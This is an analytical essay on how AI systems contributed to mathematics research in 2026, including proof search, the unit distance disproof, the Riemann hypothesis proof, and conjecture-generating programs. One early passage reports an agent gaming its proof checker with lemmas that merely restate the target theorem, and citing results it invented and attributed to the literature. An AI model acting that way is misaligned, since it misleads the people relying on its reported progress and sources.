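Suppose somebody finds five independent lemmas that together imply the theorem, each with a ten-step proof. Each lemma has 3^10 = 59,049 paths, so all five have about 295,000, which the same computer could try in a third of a second. By comparison, a computer a thousand times faster could handle proofs only about six steps longer in the same time, because 3^6 = 729.

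Training instead helps by improving the guess at each step. If a better model reduced the plausible moves from three to an average of one and a half, even the undivided proof would have only about 640 million paths, and the search would take about eleven minutes. Narrowing the plausible moves is much of what AlphaProof's training achieves.

The example is idealized, because real lemmas often depend on each other and real proofs offer more than three moves. It also leaves out the work of finding the lemmas. If only one set of lemmas in a thousand worked, trying a thousand sets would take only about five minutes, but there is no list of sets to try, since a lemma can be any statement. Choosing a good one requires a sense of why the theorem might be true, which is a research skill.

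Current systems have some of this skill. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes an agent that uses Gemini to plan proofs and AlphaProof to fill in the details. Its targets included Erdős Problem 125, open since 1996, which concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to any large limit.

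The agent planned to show that they do not. AlphaProof proved the easier parts but failed after about ten minutes on the main one. The agent concluded that this goal was "too monolithic" and broke it into lemmas. One lemma showed that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, and another described the gaps between the sums at those sizes. AlphaProof then finished the proof in under three minutes. The agent chose the lemmas itself, though a person had given it the problem.

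The agent solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems the team tried. Its most highly rated unfinished proofs often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Lean accepts this as a valid outline because a theorem follows from a restatement of itself. Instructing the agent to avoid such lemmas did not help. Other outlines relied on results that the agent had made up but attributed to the literature.

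These outlines got high ratings because the kernel cannot measure how good a half-finished proof is. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a cheaper language model compare outlines for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and that model could evidently rate a restatement as progress. A simpler agent that only alternated between Gemini and Lean, without the ratings or AlphaProof, solved the same nine problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

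Finished proofs also contain weak lemmas. A lemma that a proof uses several times normally shortens the proof, since the argument appears only once. *Studying proof data with proof theory* found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. A pass-or-fail reward would explain this well, since it doesn't penalize unnecessary claims. However, a claim that doesn't shorten the final proof may still have helped the model find it, and mathlib's lower rate may reflect the years people have spent tidying it.

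### Other explanations

Checkable rewards are only one possible reason the systems are mainly solvers. The explanations below can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rewards exist only for checkable work | Fast progress on anything a program can check, however hard, and slow progress elsewhere |
| Papers leave out failed attempts | Poor results where a solver must change approach many times |
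| Limited memory and planning | Failure on work that takes people months, then progress in every part of research as models work for longer |
| A limit of the architecture | Failure wherever a new idea is necessary, whatever the training |
| Laboratories aimed at famous problems | Similar ability in other parts of research when somebody asks for it |

The results of 2026 fit the explanation from rewards. AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which were extremely hard but precisely stated, while the exposition in *First Proof* lagged behind the correctness. But people could not predict from this explanation how far the solving would go. In July, Jiang and colleagues described how provers learn from Lean's proof checks, yet still expected both problems to be out of reach.

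A published proof shows the route that worked but not the weeks of wrong turns before it, so a model that learns from papers rarely sees how a mathematician decides to abandon an approach. This gap no longer seems to hold back proving, because reinforcement learning generates enormous numbers of failed attempts and many recent provers learn from Lean's error messages. It may matter more for choosing questions, since mathematicians rarely write down why they dropped one question for another, and Lean gives no error message when a question is dull.

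A related explanation is that models have more material to learn from in some fields than in others. In his January interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt said that models were much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory than in areas such as optimization, and guessed that data was part of the reason. In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent settled two of the four open problems it tried in algebraic geometry, including one that had been open for about fifteen years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, came in November. Uneven data may still slow the systems down in some fields, but they have solved open problems in both of these.

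In July 2025, just after the Olympiad gold medals, Litt gave a longer list of obstacles in remarks that Willison quoted: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He added that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear or might already be gone.

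The first three obstacles concern long tasks. In January, Litt still considered these the biggest problem, because no model could do a task that takes a person six months. The systems that solved the famous problems got around this in part by using many agents and saving their work. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of work in total. Saved work also helps on a smaller scale. When *Eureka* restarted from its earlier attempts, its score on two sets of olympiad problems rose from 5 to 22 out of 24, though part of that gain may come from trying for longer.

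So limited memory did not stop AI systems from solving problems that had occupied people for decades. Litt's other suggestion is harder to judge. He thinks that a new technique may often be a combination of a hundred existing things, and that finding it partly takes time. If that is right, systems that can work for months should start to develop new theories without any new kind of reward. If rewards are the main reason they have not done so, longer runs should mostly bring solutions to harder problems. That is what happened in 2026, although people mostly asked the systems for solutions. Of the five obstacles Litt lists, the evidence so far best supports unclear rewards.

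The claim about architecture is that language models recombine patterns from their training text and cannot go beyond them. In April, Chen and Jiang wrote that the models relied heavily on such recombination, though they left open whether this might be a new form of intelligence. The results of 2026 contradict the claim if it means that the models cannot solve problems that resisted every known method. If it means only that they cannot form important new concepts, it makes the same prediction about today's systems as the explanation based on rewards. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same kind of model with a good reward for useful definitions, if somebody found one. If the model learned to produce such definitions, the architecture was not the obstacle. A failure would be less informative, because the reward might have been bad.

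The simplest explanation is that laboratories got solutions because they asked for them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to solve, rather than asking it to come up with good questions. Noam Brown said that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures, but his remark doesn't show how hard anyone at OpenAI had tried to make it do so. The choice of target is also related to the reward, however. Famous problems attract companies partly because a kernel can confirm the answer and nobody has to be persuaded that the question matters.

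The exposition scores from *First Proof* are some evidence against this explanation, since the systems did worse at writing than at proving even when experts scored the writing. A similar test for posing questions would need experts to rate questions from people and AI systems without knowing which were which.

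## Whether the major AI results contain new ideas, and how much people directed them

If practice on problems with checkable answers teaches a system only to try known techniques quickly, its proofs will probably combine old ideas in new ways. Specialists have compared several 2026 results with earlier literature, which gives some evidence about whether their ideas are new. People also steered some of the work much more than the rest, which affects how much credit the AI deserves for the ideas.

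### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that no other could do much better.

His arrangement is also a grid, but he used a distance that occurs often in it. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. If one shrinks the grid until √65 becomes 1, n points have about 8n pairs at distance one. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more neighbors (1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32), but they need larger grids. Erdős's method gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since C/log log n shrinks toward zero, this grows only slightly faster than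 n.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, whereas the conjecture requires δ to shrink to zero as n grows. The original proof gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works.

The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole and i² = −1. There the prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i, and each prime that splits like this doubles the number of neighbors. Erdős used more primes within the Gaussian integers. The model instead kept its primes fixed and used number systems of higher and higher degree (roughly, larger ones), in which the same prime splits into more and more factors. The elements usually become more spread out as the degree rises, but number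 theorists know of infinite sequences of systems, called class field towers, in which this spread stays limited. Each system forms a grid in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives the points.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and nine separate reactions, and trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose, the towers go back to Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers with even better properties than the proof requires. Others had used towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but those subjects involve many dimensions from the start. The new ingredient was letting the degree grow without limit in a problem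 about the plane.

Sawin explains that this was easy to miss because the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed and enlarge the grid. Every system then gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using varying systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

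Bloom says one good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth the effort, and know enough class field theory to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the same group could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Her claim is hard to test now, and Tsimerman warns that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

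To make such judgments more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers counts the difficulty as roughly 2^k plus the time needed to finish the proof. Here the hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's construction, and to let the degree of the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks this list is fairly short, and he guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, about the number of different distances among n points, would need a longer one. On this measure, a system that works a million times faster than a person needs only about 20 fewer bits of hints, because 2^20 is about a million.

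He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Bloom was a little less impressed once he learned that the result was a construction, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools.

People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. However, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's train of thought. Arul Shankar found that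 most of this text consists of attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many fields until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked on methodically.

A second system later found much the same route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Their 22-page draft has the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The people who set up the run already knew that the conjecture was false, and a hint about that would have helped the agents a lot. If they gave no hint, models from more than one company could find the idea, as one would expect of a fairly short combination of known parts.

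### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map, which moves points by polynomial formulas, always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

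In July 2026 Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that has a constant determinant and no inverse. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Alpöge announced it on social media. The map also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the conjecture for the plane.

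One can check a map like this by calculating its determinant and finding two different points that it sends to the same place. Tao noted in his analysis of the counterexample that it is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree four in three variables have 105 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^50 maps to try, and almost none of them have a constant determinant.

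So finding a counterexample can take more than a lucky search. Readers can also learn less about how it was found than they could from a long proof, because the formulas don't show why anyone would have tried them. The Next Web credits Alpöge and Fable 5 jointly, and nobody could work out from the map alone what each contributed.

### The non-sofic group and what counts as a counterexample

A group is sofic if rearrangements of large finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. The rearrangements must follow the group's multiplication rule on nearly all elements of the set, and different members of the group must give clearly different rearrangements. Mathematicians had shown that many kinds of groups are sofic, but for decades nobody could find one that is not. OpenAI's Astra constructed one, which the company announced in August among its ten results.

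Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discussed the result a few days later. He gathered from talks that whether every group is sofic was one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. But he pointed out that the literature already contained several proposals for constructing a non-sofic group, and he doubted that many experts strongly believed every group was sofic. He therefore preferred to call the group the first example of a non-sofic group, although OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample.

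The distinction matters because almost all the most famous AI results up to then looked like counterexamples, and people had started to explain them by saying that AI is good at finding counterexamples. (A count by djbinder showed that, by December, counterexamples were no more common among AI results than among human ones.) Gowers argues that finding counterexamples is not a clearly defined kind of task. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. In logical form, the theorem states that a number exists beyond which all odd numbers are such sums. One could therefore say that Vinogradov found an example of such a number, but nobody would describe it that way, because the difficulty was in finding the primes.

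In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a statement with a very similar logical form, and mathematicians do regard that as an example. It concerns how different two symmetric shapes in n dimensions can be, measured by how much you have to stretch one to fit the other. The difference can't exceed n, and for the standard shapes it is at most a fixed multiple of √n. Gluskin chose shapes with random corners and showed that they typically differ by a fixed fraction of n.

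Whether people call something a counterexample also depends on what they expected. Another of the August results is about how few colors are needed to color the lines between n points so that no triangle has all three sides the same color. One method is to number the points in binary and color each line by the first digit in which its ends differ. This takes about log₂ n colors, or five for 25 points. A better method splits the points into five groups at each stage and takes 2 log₅ n colors, or four for 25 points. OpenAI's model showed that, for any fixed multiple of log n, fewer colors are enough once n is large. Many people had expected the number of colors needed to grow like log n, so to them this was a counterexample. Gowers had once worked on the problem and weakly expected the opposite, so he saw an example of what he had been looking for.

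### Gowers's hypothesis

Gowers suspects that language models' success at finding counterexamples is a side effect of knowing a great deal of mathematics and being fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. These strengths should help most when the best approach is to try many ideas, none of them very new, until one works. He thinks this fits the reactions of experts, who are often amazed at first and then notice that a suitable expert could have found the same approach with a small hint.

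He lists eight ways to search for an example, and expects the models to be better at some than at others:

| Method | How it works | What Gowers expects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | Test a stock of familiar objects one by one | Suits the models |
| Standard constructions | Combine familiar objects, for instance by taking products | No clear view |
| Leaving the object unspecified | Start proving that it works and note what properties the proof needs | Needs judgment |
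| Proving the opposite | Try to show that no such object exists and see where the argument fails | Needs judgment |
| Successive approximation | Make a guess, find out what is wrong with it, and adjust | Needs judgment |
| Step-by-step building | Satisfy infinitely many easy conditions one after another | Suits the models |
| Random choice | Show that an object chosen at random probably works | Suits the models, unless the probabilities need a new idea |
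| Generic choice | Show that the objects that fail are rare | Suits the models |

A long search with many options at each step is hopeless unless the solver can discard most of the options early. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". When he used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, he often got a claimed reduction to a narrower question instead of an answer. He writes that this sounds promising "until it has happened five times without any obvious progress". As an experiment, he suggests changing the training rewards so that a model loses points for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature.

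He acknowledges that all of this is impression rather than measurement. He expects the gap to close, probably quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticized press coverage for nevertheless portraying him as a skeptic.

Gowers also says he would be convinced that the gap had closed if an AI proof surprised him as much as the 2016 proof of a new upper bound for the cap-set problem. The problem asks how many points one can choose in a certain n-dimensional grid of 3^n points without having three in a line. Earlier upper bounds were only slightly below 3^n, and the new one was about 2.756^n. The method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and many people quickly began to use it elsewhere.

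Sarnak's test, which would deny a system all outside data and theory, is stricter. It addresses a problem Gowers also raises, that an apparently original idea may come from something in the training data. Gowers proposes testing weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the literature. Even Deligne used other people's theory to prove the Ramanujan conjecture, so a system that failed Sarnak's test could still be doing the kind of research most mathematicians do.

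### The Unique Games Conjecture

Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, concerns puzzles in which the solver gives each point in a network one of k colors. Each line in the network has a rule that matches every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If some coloring satisfies all the rules, the solver can easily find it by picking a color for one point, following the rules along the lines, and starting again with another color if there is a conflict. Khot conjectured that the problem is much harder when a coloring can satisfy only almost all the rules. Specifically, he conjectured that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some coloring satisfies 99% of the rules from one in which no coloring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture also covers percentages closer to 100% and 0%.

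Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the closest earlier result in 2018, proving this with about half in place of 99%. OpenAI's October proof covers the whole conjecture. OpenAI's result is a theorem rather than a counterexample, but proving that a problem is hard still means constructing a method that turns any problem from a class already known to be hard into one of these puzzles. That supports Gowers's doubt about the category.

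Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her assessment is some of the best evidence that an AI proof contains more than recombination, because she knows which approaches people had tried, but it is early and comes from one specialist. Bloom's surprise at the unit distance result faded somewhat when he saw how the construction extended Erdős's grid, and the same could happen here as people study the proof further.

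Other results in the same release clearly reuse known ideas. Roman Sauer recognized a trick in two of the solutions that replaces a manifold with a measurable object made of layers. The construction comes from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behavior of moving systems. In the collection at Proofs and Prompts, he explains that he had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and that Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The two papers appear in OpenAI's solutions of problems 207 and 335. Sauer introduced his reaction with a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and reuses them. A person would get credit for noticing that Sauer's trick solved two such distant problems, and Sauer gave the AI credit too.

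### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to X stays close to its expected value, with an error not much larger than √X. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the expected value differs from the true count by not much more than a million.

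Mathematicians proved a similar statement for equations over finite number systems in the 1940s. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument for many of these equations. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions, he built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)¹⁰ is zero ten times over at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

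The proof that Alpöge found with Claude descends from Stepanov's. The difficulty is that repeated zeros are detected by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's explanation of how they got around this. They used a chain of theta lifts, an established operation that carries highly symmetric functions from one group to another, with each lift standing in for one repetition. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should contain about √X lifts, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge thinks this line will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asks what else it could be.

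The argument also uses many other known ingredients from across number theory, including Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas, which Maier (2026) mentions in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that, as of 23 November, nobody could explain the proof end to end, including Alpöge. Mathematicians are working on understanding it, and hundreds went to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Until specialists can follow the whole argument, they can't sort its ingredients into old and new as carefully as they did for the unit distance proof.

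Alpöge gives a detailed account of who did what, but he works for the company that makes Claude. The work began on 6 October, when OpenAI's release included an argument in Stepanov's style, and ended on 16 November. Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and he guided the work to a similar situation in number theory. From then on Claude's suggestions left him "in awe", and he says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

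Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with less expert guidance. In August a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not settle the hypothesis, but it unexpectedly raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November Claude had Alpöge's guidance, but it also had OpenAI's October argument to build on and may have been a stronger model, so the two attempts don't show how much difference Alpöge made. To find out, somebody would have to give the November model the October argument and no further help.

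The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also weakens one explanation of the earlier successes, that the systems were solving famous problems that happened to be easy for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to "Move 37", a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later admired.

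Gowers's observation that language models' strongest theorems were not at the level of their strongest counterexamples no longer holds after the October and November proofs. His hypothesis about judgment is harder to assess. The Riemann proof draws on an enormous range of mathematics, as he would predict, but its chain of √X theta lifts does not look like something found by working through standard moves. The chain also fits his description of the best ideas as surprising at first and natural in hindsight. However, Alpöge chose which branch of the search to explore, so some of the judgment was his. The Unique Games proof may be a better test of the model's own judgment, if OpenAI used its usual procedure for it. Nobody yet knows whether either proof will lead to a rush of new work like the one that followed the cap-set result.

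### From one prompt to ten thousand agents

Most of the October results came from a single prompt to one agent. In the unit distance case, too, people chose the problem and checked the answer but gave no help in between. Alpöge, however, took part in the mathematics, at least in the first part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

The largest disclosed run used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The number of agents is a measure of computing and doesn't show how much people directed them, since one person can steer a single agent closely or leave thousands to work alone.

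Reports that AI "solved Navier–Stokes" also need some qualification. The Clay institute's problem has four versions, and proving any one is enough for the prize. Two versions require a proof that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. The other two require a proof that smoothness can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's model proved that smoothness can break down with a force, in a fluid that starts at rest. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the force is essential to this example. The proof doesn't show whether smoothness can break down in a moving fluid with no outside force, which many people would regard as the more natural question.

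In some work, people supply the method as well as the problem. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. From one solution in fractions, such as x = 3 and y = 5, you can construct others by drawing straight lines. The rank of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed, along with a finite set of special ones, to produce all the others this way. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and by early 2026 the record was only 29. According to Quanta Magazine, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

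Those searches used the technique Elkies pioneered, which starts with a family of curves that already share many independent solutions and looks for members with extra ones. Three steps in three months is remarkable when the previous step took 18 years, but Elkies's technique determined where to look. The records also leave open whether ranks have a limit, the question mathematicians most want to answer.

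The cases show no simple relation between how much people directed the AI and how new the ideas were. People gave almost no direction on the unit distance proof, which used mostly known ingredients. They gave more on the Riemann proof, whose central idea may be newer. A person can steer a system toward an idea that neither would have had alone, as human collaborators often do for each other.

Gowers's measure of difficulty could make such comparisons less vague. Someone could go through a project's record and estimate how many bits of information people supplied in hints, from "look for a counterexample" to a suggestion about which toy setting to study. The human contribution would then be the amount by which those hints reduced the difficulty. But companies would have to publish complete records, rather than a few prompts or an edited train of thought.

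### How far recombination separates AI from human research

In May, Gowers wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that clever AI arguments often turned out to have precedents. He said one could still "just about" take comfort in the thought that language models only put existing knowledge together, but noted that a lot of perfectly good human mathematics does the same. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* described the unit distance proof as impressive but not a radical break with earlier work. Shankar, who had read the proof closely, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". The two judgments are compatible, because combining a class field tower with a problem about points in the plane was itself a rare idea.

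Wood points out that if a person had found the unit distance proof and cited none of the related work, other mathematicians would assume that the person didn't know that work and had the ideas independently. A language model, however, has in some sense read all of it. Nobody can easily tell whether the model reinvented an idea or retrieved it, so the usual way of giving credit doesn't work. Running a model without internet access, as *Stellar Colosseum* did, doesn't solve this, since the earlier papers may be in its training data.

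This matters for who deserves credit, but it is a poor reason to say that people do research and AI systems do not. Mathematicians also learn from papers, forget where they saw an idea, and apply it elsewhere. Daniel Litt told Nature that nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, and that it is unclear whether people have some "secret sauce". Without an explanation of human originality, critics can call almost any proof a recombination once they have found the earlier ideas it uses.

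It is more useful to ask what other people can do with an idea. Bloom judges an AI proof by whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and his answer for the unit distance proof is a "moderated yes". Number theory turns out to be much more useful for such problems than people suspected. Mathematicians have already applied related techniques to Erdős's conjecture about sums and products, but Sawin found serious obstacles when he tried to extend the method to two closer problems. One is how few different distances n points can have. There, a prime of size 101 improves the count by a factor of only about 1.01, which is too little to offset the larger number system, whereas in the unit distance problem each suitable prime doubles the number of neighbors.

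By this standard, the unit distance proof contains a useful new idea of moderate reach, comparable to what a strong mathematician might contribute in a good paper. Moshkovitz's judgment suggests that the Unique Games proof contains a more original one, and the chain of theta lifts may be another. Recombining existing ideas therefore does not set the systems' work apart from most human research on stated problems. There is much less evidence that the systems have produced ideas on the scale of Galois's groups, which people later used in many subjects unrelated to the original equations.

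## Whether AI systems can pose questions worth asking

The work that led to Galois's groups began with a better question, which Lagrange had asked some sixty years earlier. A computer can print well-formed mathematical statements endlessly, but almost none are worth anyone's time, so the hard part of posing questions is choosing them. Researchers call the worth of a question or theorem to mathematicians its interestingness, which is separate from whether it is true. Any program that makes conjectures needs some rule that stands in for interestingness.

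### Three early programs

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It compared numerical properties of the graphs in its collection and proposed inequalities that held for all of them. It discarded any inequality that its earlier conjectures already implied, such as A ≤ C when it had conjectured A ≤ B and B ≤ C. One conjecture it kept was that, in any graph with a path between every two points, the average distance between points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. The mathematician Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

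HR, a program that Simon Colton and his colleagues built in the late 1990s, scored its output on four criteria. Roughly, a conjecture scored well on novelty if HR had not already found an equivalent one, on surprise if it connected concepts that HR had built in different ways, on applicability if it covered many of the known examples, and on comprehensibility if its terms had short definitions. "Every even prime is less than 3" scores poorly on applicability because it covers only the number 2.

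The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. It computes a huge number of candidate formulas to a few digits, keeps those that match a constant, and discards the ones that fail when it computes more digits. Here is a formula of the kind it searches for:

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

Stopping at the 7 gives 2.7183, which is correct to four decimal places. A program that tries millions of formulas can find a match that short by luck, but a match to a hundred digits is almost certainly not luck.

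The Ramanujan Machine's rule mostly tests whether a formula is true. Its users had already decided that tidy formulas for e and π were worth having, just as Fajtlowicz had decided that inequalities between graph properties were. People had narrowed the choice before the rules were applied, which made selection easier.

### Conjectures as training material

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's STP (2025) makes conjectures to train a prover. One language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As the conjecturer, it receives a known theorem with its proof and writes a related statement in Lean. As the prover, it tries many times to prove the new statement, and Lean checks each attempt. STP then trains the conjecturer to write more statements like those the prover proved only rarely, and trains the prover on the proofs that worked. As the prover improves, the old conjectures become too easy, so the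 conjecturer has to write harder ones.

STP's rule for choosing conjectures avoids statements that the prover always or never proves, since a model learns nothing from those. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems in Lean, about twice the share of the best earlier method. But as with AlphaProof's choice of practice statements, the rule measures only how hard a statement is for the prover. Nobody rated STP's conjectures for interest, and mathematicians had no reason to take them up, because they were only practice material for the prover.

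A conjecturer can be a poor source even of exercises. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar system that trained itself in arithmetic, group theory and logic. In one version, the share of arithmetic conjectures that the prover could prove rose sharply during training because the conjecturer was writing mostly trivial statements. It kept adding new combinations of assumptions that the proofs did not need, and the most common conclusion was often 0 = 0. A version that also learned from statements its proof attempts reached along the way did not show this rise.

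Systems that alternate between conjecturing and proving can arrive at statements that mathematicians care about. The system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) rediscovered a research-level theorem this way. However, its developers acknowledge that the propositions they highlight were "relatively natural to conjecture", and the theorem may have appeared in the language model's training text.

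### Conjectures from the research literature

Newer systems start from research papers, so their questions are at least close to ones that somebody has cared about. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to find the next Riemann hypothesis. The system looks for areas of mathematics with partial results and unexplained patterns, and writes conjectures in them. It scores the conjectures for how foundational, novel and significant they are, then translates them into Lean. One Lean command checks whether a theorem already in the library settles the statement, and another tries an automatic proof.

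All 20 candidates passed the Lean checks, so the checks could not help anyone choose among them. An unimportant statement such as "The 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even" would also pass, because no library theorem settles it and the automatic proof would fail. Wong and colleagues describe the checks as probes of triviality rather than mathematical judgments, so the claim that the candidates are important rests on the earlier scores.

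MECA, which Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, released in the summer of 2026, tries to make sure that a conjecture is neither hopeless nor already solved. It does this by looking for partial proofs while it is still writing the statement:

1. From a set of papers or a broad open problem, MECA drafts a research direction. The draft records the closest known result, the proposed advance and some ways it could fail. A reviewing agent rejects restatements, direct consequences of known theorems and superficial changes of parameters.
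2. MECA fixes the central object, the assumptions it may use and the simplifications that would make the problem too easy. Later steps cannot change these.
3. Explorer agents write a precise statement and look for arguments that prove or refute part of it. Critic agents check the statement and each argument, and the explorers revise.
4. Another agent judges how far the accepted arguments reach. If they prove too little, the statement goes back to the explorers. If they seem to prove everything, MECA sets it aside as possibly solved. It goes forward if the arguments do a real part of the work and leave one to three precise gaps.
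5. A final agent, which has not seen the arguments, looks for a quick proof or a counterexample.

Long and colleagues give an example from optimization, where a method moves step by step toward the best value of something. Each step depends on a chosen function, and the goal is to show that two similar functions lead to similar steps. If the first function's curvature is at least 2 and the two curvatures differ by at most 0.1, a short argument shows that the two steps end within 5% of a step's length of each other. But the bounds hold only in a certain region, and it has not yet been proved that both steps end there. MECA would record this as the gap. Another argument might fill it, or it might become the open part of the conjecture.

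In one of two tests of MECA, Long and colleagues chose 20 research papers from after 2023, gave the system only seven earlier papers on each topic, and measured how close its conjectures came to the result in the hidden paper. MECA averaged 69 out of 100, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted a conjecture and revised it five times. MECA did better on the central claim (21 points out of 30, against 15), but both systems were poor at identifying where the result stops holding (6 out of 15, against 2.5).

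Recovering a published result is a good test because a referee has already judged the result worth publishing. But whoever picked the seven earlier papers knew which result they were supposed to lead to, and the underlying models may have been trained on the hidden papers. Both systems had the first advantage and probably the second, so the difference between their results is more informative than the 69.

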